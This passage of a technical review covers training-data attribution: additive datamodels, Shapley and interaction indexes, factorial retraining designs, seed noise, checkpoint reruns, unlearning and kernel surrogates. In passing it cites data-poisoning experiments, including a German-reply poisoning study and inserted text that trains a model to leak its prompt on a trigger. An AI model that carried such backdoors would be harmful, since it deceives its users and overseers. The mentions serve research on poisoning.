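| One source | 0 | 18 | 72 | 54 |
| Both sources | 72 | 54 | 72 | 90 |

Both fits have coefficients of 36, so an investigator who looks only at the coefficients again cannot distinguish the two cases. The errors do distinguish them, because every prediction is off by 18 points and the errors for the two pairs have opposite signs.

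One remedy is to add a term for each pair to the regression. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) describes a result which implies that, when p is 1/2, the best coefficient for a pair in such a regression is its Banzhaf interaction index, the unweighted average of Δ(T) over all T. The indexes for the two pairs above are 72 and −72. Datamodels with kernels or tensors, such as those of Heidari and colleagues, are meant to capture larger combinations without listing every one.

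### How well an additive model can fit a joint effect

Suppose a behaviour appears exactly when all k sources are present, and each training run includes each source independently with probability p. The score is 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 otherwise. All k sources are present with probability pᵏ, so the variance of the score is pᵏ(1 − pᵏ).

Including one source makes a difference only if the other k − 1 are there, so each coefficient in the additive fit is pᵏ⁻¹. The variance of a source's presence is p(1 − p), and each source therefore explains a variance of p²ᵏ⁻²·p(1 − p). Adding up the k sources and dividing by the total variance gives the share of the variance that the additive fit explains:

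R² = k·pᵏ⁻¹·(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ).

| Sources required | R² at p = 0.1 | R² at p = 0.5 | R² at p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

A fairly good linear fit therefore does not rule out interaction. At p = 0.5, an additive model explains two thirds of the variance in a behaviour that neither source produces alone. At p = 0.9, where each run leaves out about a tenth of the sources, it explains 95%. Most people would read that as strong evidence that the effects are additive.

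Other sources with their own additive effects would raise R² further. Seed noise lowers it, so a low R² doesn't prove interaction either. The investigator needs repeated runs on the same data to find out how much of the error is noise.

The pattern reverses for redundant sources. With two interchangeable sources and p = 0.9, R² is only 0.18. But the score changes only when both sources are missing, which happens in one run in a hundred, so a small experiment might not include such a run.

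### The choice of reference point

The coefficients also depend on p. For the complementary pair, each source has a coefficient of 72p, because it matters only when the other is present. For the redundant pair, each coefficient is 72(1 − p).

| Inclusion probability p | Complementary | Redundant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 64.8 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
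| Close to 1 | 72 | 0 |

The coefficient equals the source-alone effect near p = 0, where the other sources are almost always absent, and the leave-one-source-out effect near p = 1, where they are almost always present. The Shapley value is the average of the coefficient over all p from 0 to 1. This averaging removes the trend that distinguishes the two columns, so the Shapley value is 36 in both.

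An investigator can find this trend by fitting one datamodel at a low p and another at a high p. A source whose coefficient rises with p mostly complements the others, and one whose coefficient falls is mostly redundant with them. For the pump maker's four datasets, the coefficient is zero at both ends of the range of p and about 28 at p = 0.5, so only a test on partial mixtures would detect any of them. The trend doesn't help with source C in the earlier example, because its opposite effects cancel at every p.

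The best reference point depends on the decision. A developer who wants to remove one source from an existing mixture needs to know its effect relative to the full set. Someone choosing the first dataset for a new model would care more about each dataset's effect relative to the empty set. Scores from different reference points can disagree completely even when both are correct, so the disagreement does not imply measurement error.

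Saunshi and colleagues accept that an arbitrary function could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, but they think a real network probably changes little when its training set grows by 20%. That seems reasonable if the extra data resembles the rest, but less so if it comes from a new kind of source.

### Stability and the cost of checking for interactions

Saunshi and colleagues also explain why additive fits might work as well as they do. An outcome function is *noise-stable* if a random training set usually gives a similar score to a second set made from it by redrawing each unit's inclusion with probability 1 − ρ. The more units a term involves, the less correlated its values on the two sets are, so a stable function can't put too much weight on terms that involve many units.

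They express this as a bound. Let h(ρ) be the average product of the two scores, so that h(1) is the average squared score. Then

(weight of terms of order two and above)/h(1) ≤ (1 − h(ρ)/h(1))/(1 − ρ²).

Dividing by h(1), the average squared score, can hide interactions because h(1) includes the square of the mean. Suppose a score has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 5, and all the variation comes from interactions. The left-hand side is then 25/8,125, or 0.3%, even though an additive model would explain none of the variation.

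Wang and colleagues give a version that divides by the variance and uses the correlation between the two scores. This fixes the problem with the mean but makes the bound weak. Even for an additive function the correlation is only ρ, and interactions can only reduce it, so the right-hand side never falls below 1/(1 + ρ), which is at least one half. However stable the scores are, this bound can't show that an additive fit explains more than half of the variation.

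Saunshi and colleagues propose a more informative test. The function h(ρ) is a polynomial in ρ, and its coefficients are the weights of the constant term, the single-unit terms, the pair terms and so on. The investigator estimates h at a few values of ρ, fits a low-degree polynomial, and subtracts the constant and single-unit weights from h(1) to get the total weight of all the interactions. The number of training runs required grows as 1/ε³ for an error of ε but does not depend on the number of training units, whereas an ordinary regression may need runs in proportion to the number of units.

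They tried the test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, by training 36,000 networks, each on about half of a pool of 10,000 images. At about 30 seconds per network, that is some 300 hours of computing. For almost half of 1,000 test images, interactions made up less than a tenth of the average squared score (which again includes the mean). The additive fit was much worse for images that were hard for the networks to classify.

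The test gives only a total, so it doesn't identify which units interact. It also saves little when the units are ten large sources, because an additive regression then has only 11 coefficients to estimate.

### When the effects of single examples don't add up

Attribution scores with a low average error can still poorly predict the effect of removing a particular set of training examples. Saunshi and colleagues show that the effect of removing a group of related examples can exceed the sum of their separate effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

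Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever its training data includes at least 11 of 21 related examples, and each training run includes each example independently with probability 0.9. Removing one example changes the answer only if exactly 10 of the other 20 are present, which happens about six times in a million. The individual effects of 11 examples therefore add up to about 0.007 percentage points of accuracy. But removing all 11 together makes the answer wrong every time, which lowers accuracy by nearly 100 points, about 14,000 times the sum.

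Changing the scale can fix a softer version of this problem. If the probability f of a correct answer follows an S-shaped logistic curve as related examples are added, its log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), is linear in the number of those examples. The effects of single examples on the log-odds then add up exactly. *Datamodels* used a similar scale, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain its good results.

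The same change of scale could make a complementary pair of sources look additive. Suppose a behaviour starts with log-odds of −10 (a rate of about 0.005%), and each of two sources adds 5.5. Either source alone raises the rate to about 1%, and together they raise it to 73%. The interaction accounts for almost all of the joint effect in percentages but is zero in log-odds. An additive model of the log-odds would therefore predict the joint result correctly, provided the investigator can measure the low probabilities. Counting replies would rarely be enough to measure them, since a test with 100 replies would often contain no example of the behaviour after training on one source.

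### The case for additive scores

The evidence for additive scores on single examples is fairly strong. *Datamodels* compared its linear models' predictions with the outputs of networks trained on new random subsets of CIFAR-10, averaging 100 networks per subset to reduce seed noise. The match was nearly perfect for the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label.

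Tian and colleagues defend Shapley values on similar grounds. They assume that, for a single test example, each training example either only helps or only hurts, whatever else is in the training set, and they find few violations in practice. Under that assumption, they prove that the sum of the Shapley values in a training set is a good guide to whether the model gets the test example right. The sum is not a good guide to accuracy over many test examples, because training examples with equal values may help with different parts of the test. They therefore calculate values for each test example separately and combine them with a formula that gives diminishing credit for helping with the same part of the test.

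Shapley values also work well when some data is bad. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley values rank all the clean examples above all the mislabelled ones if swapping a mislabelled example for a clean one never lowers the score. In their experiments with logistic regression, choosing the examples with the highest values did about as well as choosing at random when all the labels were correct. When many labels were wrong, choosing the highest values matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections.

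They prove a similar guarantee for any score that depends only on a weighted total of the data and never falls as that total rises. Two complementary sources satisfy this condition because the behaviour appears once the total reaches two, but the pump maker's four datasets don't satisfy it. The model succeeds with A and B or with A′ and B′, and fails with A and A′ or with B and B′. Together, the two successful pairs contain the same four datasets as the two failing pairs, so no set of weights can put both successful totals above both failing ones. All four Shapley values are equal, so a developer who uses them to choose two datasets has to pick at random and will choose a failing pair a third of the time.

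### From many examples to a few large sources

The argument from stability depends on the size of the units. When an experimenter redraws a tenth of the choices about which images to include from a pool of 10,000, about 500 images enter or leave the training set. They come from every part of the pool, so the set's composition stays almost the same. With ten sources, the same procedure leaves the training set unchanged about 60% of the time and otherwise adds or removes at least one whole source.

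An additive model of single examples can therefore fit almost perfectly and still miss an interaction between sources. Suppose sources A and B have 100,000 examples each, and the behaviour score is 72 times the fraction of A included times the fraction of B included. An investigator fits a linear datamodel to random halves of the 200,000 examples. Each training set has 50,000 examples from each source, give or take about 160, so none comes close to leaving out a source.

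Over such a narrow range, the product of the two fractions is almost linear, and the additive fit explains 99.9995% of the variation. The coefficients of A's examples add up to 36, so the fit predicts that removing A from the full mixture would lower the score by 36 points, but the true loss is 72. If the investigator had included or excluded whole sources instead, the coefficients would have been the same, but R² would have been 0.67, which would have given some warning.

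The defence of additive scores therefore doesn't automatically extend to whole sources. The CIFAR-10 experiments resampled single images, so they are weak evidence about the effect of removing a whole source. Some mixtures may well be close to additive, particularly if their sources have much in common, but only experiments that vary whole sources can establish this.

### Exact results for nearest-neighbour models

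For most models, calculating an exact Shapley value or interaction index requires training on every possible subset of the data. *Nearest-neighbour* models are an exception. They classify a new item from the labels of the k most similar training examples, and they need no training in the usual sense.

*Optimizing Data Shapley Interaction Calculation from O(2n) to O(tn2) for KNN models* (Belaid, ElMekki and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the exact Shapley–Taylor index for every pair of training examples. The time required grows with the number of test examples times the square of the number of training examples, instead of doubling with every added training example. The behaviour score is the number of correctly labelled examples among the k nearest, divided by k. While the training set has fewer than k examples, each example adds its own contribution and there are no interactions.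 Interactions arise once the neighbourhood is full and a new example replaces the most distant one. This rule is simple enough that a short formula can sum its effects over all subsets.

In a test on 600 artificial points in two classes, points in the same class interacted negatively, as redundant examples should, while points in different classes barely interacted. Mislabelled points behaved like members of the opposite class, so the table of interactions could help find labelling errors.

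Most of the later progress concerns values for single examples. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) introduced a faster exact method for models that give closer neighbours more weight. Adding an example can change the score in only a few ways, so the algorithm can count subsets instead of evaluating each one. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) extended exact calculation to numerical predictions, and the calculation took 8.5 seconds per test item for 100,000 training points.

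Lyu and Peng also used the exact values to check the usual method of estimating Shapley values from random orders. They gave both methods the same computing time and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With ten test items, τ fell from 0.93 for 150 training points to 0.34 for 100,000. Estimates for large training sets may therefore be poor even when the exact values would be informative.

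These shortcuts don't extend to neural networks. In a nearest-neighbour model, an example outside the nearest k has no effect on the prediction, and the score for any subset can be computed from a list of examples sorted by distance. In a neural network, every example can change parameters that all the others also affect, and no known formula gives v(S) without training on S. Some researchers instead run a nearest-neighbour model on a network's internal features, but the resulting scores describe that model rather than the network.

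The substitute can also rule out the interactions an investigator is looking for. Under Belaid and colleagues' score, two sources that each score zero alone must score zero together. Any example among the k nearest in the combined data is also among the k nearest in its own source, so combining the sources can't add a correctly labelled neighbour that neither source had alone.

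## Retraining with sources left out, alone and in pairs

Since no formula gives v(S) for a neural network, researchers judge attribution methods that use less compute by how well they predict the results of retraining. An investigator who retrains has to decide which sources to leave out together, what to put in their place and how often to repeat each run. A poor choice can hide an interaction or make one appear where none exists.

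### How many runs ten sources need

| Models trained | Number of runs | Largest group of interchangeable sources the runs can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full mixture, and each source left out | 11 | None |
| The same, plus every pair left out | 56 | 2 |
| The same, plus every triple left out | 176 | 3 |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 10 |

If three sources each contain the material that a behaviour needs, the score falls only when all three are left out. The 176 runs would therefore reveal this overlap, but the 56 would not, because they leave out at most two sources at a time.

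Leaving out a pair gives an interaction term measured against the full mixture:

v(all) − v(all but A) − v(all but B) + v(all but A and B).

This is Δ(T) with the other eight sources as T, and it can differ a lot from the interaction the same two sources would have by themselves. Suppose the pump maker's four datasets are mixed with six irrelevant ones. Leaving out both copies of the product-to-plant list lowers the score from 80 to 5, so the term for that pair is 80 − 80 − 80 + 5 = −75, which correctly marks them as redundant. But leaving out one list of each kind doesn't change the score, so the term for that pair is zero, even though the model needs both kinds. To detect that need, the investigator has to treat the two copies of each list as one source and train once more without any of the four, which gives a term of 80 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 75.

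*Screening* saves runs by testing pairs only among the sources that matter individually. If only three of the ten sources change the score when left out alone, testing the pairs among them takes three more runs, for a total of 14. Screening detects interactions between two complementary sources but misses those between redundant ones, because leaving out one redundant source alone doesn't change the score.

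In an experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The score was the rate of detection with an injection minus the rate without one. OLMo-3.1-32B scored −11.5 points before training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 14.4 after training on a sample of 5,000 such pairs. When any one subject area was left out of the training data, the score was between 8.3 and 14.2. Training on a single area gave scores between 3.8 and 14.9. Removing one area therefore reduced the 26-point rise by at most about 6 points. A screen for large drops would have discarded every area, even though training on any one alone raised the score by at least 15 points.

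### Fractional designs

A *full factorial* design trains a model on every combination of sources, and a *fractional* one trains on a balanced selection of those combinations. The fractional design needs fewer runs, but they cannot separate certain effects, a problem called *aliasing*.

In the earlier example with three datasets, a model could name a pump's region only if it had learned from all of them. A half-fraction uses four models instead of eight, for example those trained on A alone, B alone, C alone and all three, which score 5, 5, 5 and 80. The two models with A average 42.5 and the two without it average 5, so A appears to add 37.5 points. Over all eight combinations, A adds only 18.75 on average. The rest of the apparent effect is the interaction between B and C, because in these four runs A is present exactly when B and C are both present or both absent. The other half-fraction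 consists of the untrained model and the three pairs. All four score 5, so that experiment would show no effect.

Larger designs alias effects with interactions among more sources. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that a *resolution V* design keeps the effects of single factors and pairs separate, which suits functions with no interactions among three or more factors. For ten sources, the smallest standard design of this kind has 128 runs.

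*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows how this works with small language models, though its five factors were changes to the architecture and optimiser, not data sources. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two seeds. The main gains mostly added up, and some small interactions appeared with both seeds. But each pair's interaction was aliased with the three-way interaction of the other factors, and repeating the runs could not separate them. The effect of an extra gate in the attention layers also depended heavily on the reference point. The gate improved predictions when added to the plain model, but made almost no difference on average across the selected combinations.

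*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used a similar half-fraction only to screen single factors, then studied interactions in a follow-up with fewer factors. This is sensible if the important factors have visible effects in the first stage. It's risky with data sources, because redundancy among three or more of them creates high-order terms that a resolution V design assumes are negligible.

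### Removing a source or replacing it

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens, of which 50 billion are web pages, 30 billion code and 20 billion maths. An investigator can leave out the code and train on the remaining 70 billion tokens, but this also shortens training. The investigator can instead keep the run at 100 billion tokens by replacing the code, but then the model sees more web pages and maths.

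| Mixture | Total tokens if the dataset shrinks (billions) | Web tokens if other sources fill the gap (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 100 | 50 |
| Without code | 70 | 71.4 |
| Without maths | 80 | 62.5 |
| Without either | 50 | 100 |

Shrinking the dataset and filling the gap can each create an interaction between code and maths even if neither affects the behaviour. Suppose the score depends only on the length of training and rises by 10 points with every doubling. If the dataset shrinks, the score falls by 5.1 points when code is removed, 3.2 when maths is removed and 10 when both are. The interaction term is 5.1 + 3.2 − 10, or about −1.6 points if the drops aren't rounded first, so code and maths look slightly redundant. Suppose instead that the score rises by 1 point for every extra 5 billion tokens of web text. If the gap is filled, the score rises by 4.3 points when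 code is removed, 2.5 when maths is removed and 10 when both are. The interaction term is then 10 − 4.3 − 2.5 = 3.2 points, so code and maths look complementary, and each seems to suppress the behaviour.

Developers often keep the training length fixed when they leave out a source, so other text takes its place. *PashtoCorp* (2026), which describes a collection of Pashto text, reports training runs that each left out one of six groups of sources and lasted 400 steps, on at most 100 million words. Leaving out the web crawl raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.06 to 6.58. This increase compares the web text with the text that replaced it, so a different replacement could have given a different figure.

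The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which half the training data came from an established mixture and half from one new source. Such a test measures the combined effect of adding the new source and halving everything else. It can reveal a conflict between the new source and the established mixture, but not an interaction between two new sources, because no run includes both.

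Removing the same amount of other text can check for the effect of volume. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English-pretrained model on Persian and tested whether it could recall in Persian facts it had learned in English. They removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts. For comparison, they made a second dataset by removing a similar amount of text at random while keeping all the sentences relevant to those facts. A difference between the two resulting models therefore can't be due to volume alone.

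The same study shows that removal can be incomplete. When Oji and colleagues deleted only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, the remaining text still gave the model some information about the fact. Removing a whole source can also be incomplete, because sources overlap. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a Hindi training set built from documents that several web collections had in common. A model trained on it scored 0.087, and the score was the same when the experimenters left out CulturaX, one of the collections. An investigator who removes a source by its label may leave many of its documents in the mixture under other labels.

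The safest course is to try more than one kind of removal and see whether the results agree. They agreed in Clarke and colleagues' German-reply experiment, where the behaviour almost disappeared whether the experimenters left out the clean lists or replaced them with more poisoned lists or with general instructions.

### Seed noise

Repeating each run reduces the extra noise in an interaction term, but at a price. If seed noise has a standard deviation of σ and the investigator trains n models on each mixture, the average for one mixture has a variance of σ²/n. A single removal adds up two such variances and a two-source interaction adds up four, so the standard errors are

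single removal: √2·σ/√n

two-source interaction: 2σ/√n.

With a standard deviation across seeds of σ = 5 points and n = 3 seeds per configuration, the standard error is 4.1 points for the effect of removing one source and 5.8 points for a two-source interaction. For the same precision, a two-source interaction needs twice as many seeds per configuration as a single removal, and a three-source interaction, which combines eight averages, needs four times as many.

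To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs four seeds per mixture for a single removal and eight for an interaction. If the investigator tests all 45 pairs of ten sources, about two will pass a 5% test by chance even if no sources interact. With three seeds per mixture, the standard correction for this (Bonferroni) raises the size an estimated interaction must reach to be significant from about 11 points to about 19.

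Distributing the seeds unevenly lowers the standard error, because the full mixture enters all 45 interaction terms and each single removal enters nine, whereas each pair removal enters only one. With eight seeds for the full mixture and for each single removal, and three for each pair removal, the standard error is 4.2 points for a total of 223 runs. Spreading the same number of runs evenly would give 5.0. Fractional designs lower the error further, because every run contributes to every estimate. With 128 runs, one per mixture, and σ = 5, the standard error of a pair's average interaction is 1.8 points. But this average is taken over mixtures that mostly lack about half the sources, so it may differ from the interaction in the full mixture.

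The size of σ depends on the behaviour. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found standard deviations between seeds of up to 2 percentage points on most of its multiple-choice tests, for models with a billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, three seeds give a standard error of 1.6 points for a removal and 2.3 for an interaction. Behaviours that appear suddenly can vary far more. For example, Clarke and colleagues' two sets of runs gave German-reply rates 22 points apart for the same proportion of poisoned data. But if a behaviour appears only when both sources are present, three of the four averages are zero with almost no noise, and the interaction's standard error falls to about σ/√n.

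An investigator therefore has to measure σ by repeating runs. Sengupta first estimated it from the spread of the effects in a single set of runs, using a method that assumes most effects are close to zero. The estimate was about six times too high, because many of the effects were real.

### Ten interventions in one training run

To avoid so many runs, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) propose, in *Train Once, Answer All*, carrying out several experiments in a single training run. They carried out ten while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Among other things, they inserted invented facts, maths problems, benchmark answers and text that trains the model to leak its prompt when a trigger appears. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the original findings.

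The approach relies on the experiments being independent, meaning that each one's outcome has the same distribution whichever others are present. Checking this directly would require the many pretraining runs the approach is meant to avoid, so Bordt and Pawelczyk test for dependence with short continuations of an existing run.

They start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, that has seen 210 billion tokens. They train it for another 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens, with roughly 1% of the text replaced by data from one experiment, and then measure the outcomes of every experiment. They repeat this from the same checkpoint for each of the other experiments, and finally insert the data from all of them at once. Subtracting the checkpoint's scores gives a table of changes, with a row for each training run and a column for each outcome. To see how large a change could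 be due to chance, they also train for 2,000 steps without inserting anything and record how much each score fluctuates.

Each experiment's data clearly changed its own outcome and had no significant effect on the others. Repeating the test with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters gave the same result. Inserting the answers to ten standard benchmarks instead did produce dependencies. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

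But most of this table doesn't measure interactions. The entry for experiment 1's data and experiment 2's outcome is the effect of one dataset alone on a score, as in source-alone training. Such a test would miss the interaction between Clarke and colleagues' poisoned and clean lists, since neither list produces German replies alone. The ARC result is likewise a direct effect of one dataset on another test's score. Only the run with all the data inserted can reveal an interaction, by producing an outcome that differs from the sum of the separate effects. In the ten-experiment study, this run agreed well with the separate ones, which is evidence against large interactions. But it covers only one combination of the data, in which positive and negative interactions could cancel.

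There is also little reason to expect the same independence from whole sources. The experiments mostly inserted small amounts of unusual text and measured narrow outcomes closely tied to it, while over 98% of the training data stayed the same. Removing a code collection would change much more of the data and could affect almost any score. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments may depend on each other if they change a significant fraction of the data or target similar behaviours. Some combinations may also need more than 100 steps to take effect.

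### Restarting from a checkpoint

The short test would not work for one of the ten experiments, which removed certain texts from all of pretraining to see whether the model could still complete them word for word. The checkpoint had already been trained on those texts many times, and leaving them out for another 100 steps would not undo that.

This affects any attempt to save money by retraining only part of a run. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) set out a general procedure for doing so in *Rewriting History*. Investigators choose test questions that the model answers correctly at some point in training, find documents in the preceding stretch of data that might explain the answers, and remove or edit those documents. They then return to the checkpoint before that stretch, restore both the model's parameters and the optimiser's saved state, and train on the altered data. Any difference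 from the original model comes from the edits, apart from the usual noise.

The result applies only to that stretch of training. If a source is spread evenly through pretraining, the model has already learned from its earlier documents, which can make up for the ones removed later, so a real dependence may look weak or absent. Another problem is that the model may have already combined two complementary sources before the checkpoint. Nadkarni and colleagues also caution that removing large sets of documents shifts word frequencies and subject matter, so a partial rerun still requires choosing between shrinking the dataset and replacing the removed documents.

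Restarting from a checkpoint is exact, however, for sources that enter only in a later stage. Someone studying the maths and programming data in Olmo 3's second stage could start each run from the end of the first stage, without repeating its trillions of tokens. The same holds for fine-tuning, so testing every pair, or even every combination, is most practical there.

### Studies that vary whole sources

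Most studies of pretraining data have removed sources one at a time. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) grouped the 22 sources of the Pile dataset into nine domains and pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving out one domain each time. Web pages and books helped most on question answering, but also contributed most to toxic output. The researchers didn't remove the two together, so the experiment can't show whether web pages and books affect either result independently.

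*DataDecide* comes closer, with three of the four mixtures needed to estimate an interaction between code and maths. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on Dolma 1.7, on Dolma 1.7 without code, and on Dolma 1.7 without code or maths, with three seeds each for the largest models. The missing mixture has code but no maths. Without it, the extra change from removing maths as well as code could be the ordinary effect of maths or an interaction with code. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) reports a positive interaction between the two, but estimates it by fitting an equation to benchmark scores.

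Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained on all the combinations of three sources. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that an automatic checker marks as correct. The sources were maths problems, programming problems and logic puzzles, and the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the average score on two programming tests. (The 73.6 follows from the averages reported for the other subjects and for all the tests together.)

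| Other training data | Without programming problems | With programming problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| Maths | 64.2 | 75.1 |
| Puzzles | 71.4 | 74.9 |
| Maths and puzzles | 44.9 | 73.6 |

Without programming problems, the interaction between maths and puzzles is 44.9 − 64.2 − 71.4 + 67.5 = −23.2 points. Neither source does much harm alone, but together they cut the score by a third. With programming problems in the mixture, the interaction shrinks to −2.4, a difference of about 21 points that is a three-source interaction. A developer who only removed single sources from the full mixture would have seen only the 29-point drop from removing the programming problems, whereas programming problems alone add only 6.5 points.

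This is the best example of its kind among realistic training sources, but it needs to be replicated. Li and colleagues report one score per mixture and no measure of seed noise. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points, single runs would give standard errors of 10 points for the two-source term and 14 for the three-source term. Training settings also differed, since every mixture with maths used the maths settings, with 12 passes through the data, while the puzzle-only model made 25. The programming score seems sensitive to the choice of maths data. One of the two maths datasets lowered it to 29.6 when used alone, but using both left it at 64.2.

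Sources described as synergistic can also have a negative interaction term. The model trained on maths and puzzles scored 49.7 on maths, against 47.5 for maths only, and Li and colleagues describe this as a synergistic benefit. But puzzles alone raised the maths score by 7.0 points, and adding them to maths raised it by only 2.2. The interaction term is therefore about −4.8, so the two sources are partly redundant for this score, even though the combination is the better choice.

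### Unlearning instead of retraining

*Machine unlearning* tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data, which would avoid retraining. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, used it to study 48 datasets with Llama-2-7B. They adjusted the model's parameters to make the target text less probable, the reverse of normal training. Whenever the model got worse at other text, they trained it on samples of that text until it recovered, then resumed unlearning.

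Unlearning stopped when the model predicted the target text as badly as the original model predicted a scrambled version of it. The resulting model is a questionable stand-in for one that never saw the source. A model that never saw the source would still know grammar and would have learned much of the same content from other sources. Unlearning may erase that knowledge too, so it can make a redundant source appear to have a large effect when retraining without that source would show little change.

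Unlearning one source can also make a model worse on related ones. When Zhao and colleagues made a model unlearn Wikipedia's maths articles, its perplexity on them rose from 5.6 to 28.1, but its perplexity on physics articles also nearly doubled, from 5.5 to 10.6. Perplexity on linguistics articles hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the method works, since physics is closer to maths than linguistics is. A model retrained without the maths articles might also be worse at physics, so only retraining one would show how much of the change is a side effect of the unlearning.

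In one study, researchers made a model unlearn one dataset at a time, recorded the changes in 19 abilities, and calculated how strongly these changes correlated between datasets. They call two datasets "complementary" if the correlation is negative, as it was for Wikipedia and the less popular StackExchange posts (−0.58). If the correlation is strongly positive, as it was for research papers in economics and statistics, they conclude that the two datasets can partly substitute for each other.

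These correlations are not interaction terms, because no model in the comparison has unlearned both datasets. They can even indicate the opposite of the true relationship. The pump maker's product-to-plant and plant-to-town lists are complementary in the sense used here, because neither helps to work out where a pump comes from without the other. Perfect unlearning of either list would destroy that ability and leave unrelated abilities alone. The two profiles would therefore be identical across tests of all these abilities, and their correlation of 1 would class the lists as substitutes.

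## Models fitted to many retraining runs

Comparing single removals can mislabel a pair of sources because no model in the comparison lacks both. An investigator can avoid this by training many models on random combinations of sources, so that for each pair, some models have both sources, some have one and some have neither. The investigator then measures each model's behaviour score, fits a formula that predicts the score from the sources included, and tests it on combinations kept out of the fit. If the predictions are good, the formula can be used in place of v(S) to estimate the four values in an interaction term without four new training runs.

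A linear datamodel has no interaction terms. Adding one for each pair gives

v(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the sources in S and the second over the pairs in S. The coefficient θᵢⱼ is the estimated interaction between sources i and j. Each of d sources can pair with d − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are d(d − 1)/2 pair terms. Triples add another d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6.

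| Sources | Pairs | Triples | Terms of all orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 276 | 2,024 | 16.8 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |

Ordinary regression needs at least one run per coefficient. That is feasible for a model of the pairs among ten sources, but a model with every term up to triples for 24 sources has 2,325 coefficients. Methods for larger problems must assume which kinds of interactions are likely, and their results depend on whether the data fits that assumption.

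### Kernel datamodels

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, assume that similar mixtures lead to similar scores. They measure similarity with a *radial-basis kernel*,

k(S, S′) = exp(−γh),

where h is the number of sources that are in one mixture but not the other, and γ controls how quickly similarity fades. The predicted score of a new mixture is a weighted sum of its similarities to the mixtures already tried. There is one weight per training run, however many interactions are possible.

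The fit can include interactions of any order, but it penalises an interaction much more heavily for each extra source involved. If presence is measured relative to its average, the kernel is equivalent to a regression with a term for every combination of sources, and each source added to a combination multiplies the penalty on its term by 1/tanh(γ/2). With 25 sources and the default γ = 1/25, that factor is about 50, so a joint effect of several sources appears in the fit only if the evidence for it is strong.

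Zhang and colleagues compared the radial-basis kernel with a linear datamodel and with kernels limited to single sources or to pairs. The table gives the prediction errors, which can be compared only within a row.

| Setting | Linear datamodel | Additive kernel | Pairwise kernel | Radial-basis kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 images | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
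| Examples in a prompt | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the improvement in the arithmetic row comes from the additive kernel, which has no interaction terms. It cuts the error from 4.6 to 2.2, probably because its penalty reduces the noise from estimating 26 coefficients with about 40 runs. For CIFAR-10, pair terms account for most of the gain. But each of the 50 "sources" there was a random sample of 1,000 images from the same collection, so the pair terms probably reflect diminishing returns from more of the same data.

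The paper's abstract reports a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out results, but the experiments measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on random subsets, which is a better test of joint effects. The kernel raised this rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.30 for modular addition, from 0.44 to 0.52 for a quadratic formula, and from 0.76 to 0.80 for the robot tasks. The arithmetic experiments used 40 runs for 25 groups of equations, which form 300 pairs. That may be enough runs to improve predictions, but it is too few to show which pairs interact.

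### Replacing training runs with gradients

Zhang and colleagues also avoid most of the retraining. For a model with parameters W that started from W₀, they approximate the output on an input x as

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x; W₀)·(W − W₀).

They compute the outputs and gradients once, at the starting model, and compress the gradients with a random projection. For each combination of sources, they fit a logistic regression with the compressed gradients as inputs. Each fit takes seconds and can run on ordinary processors.

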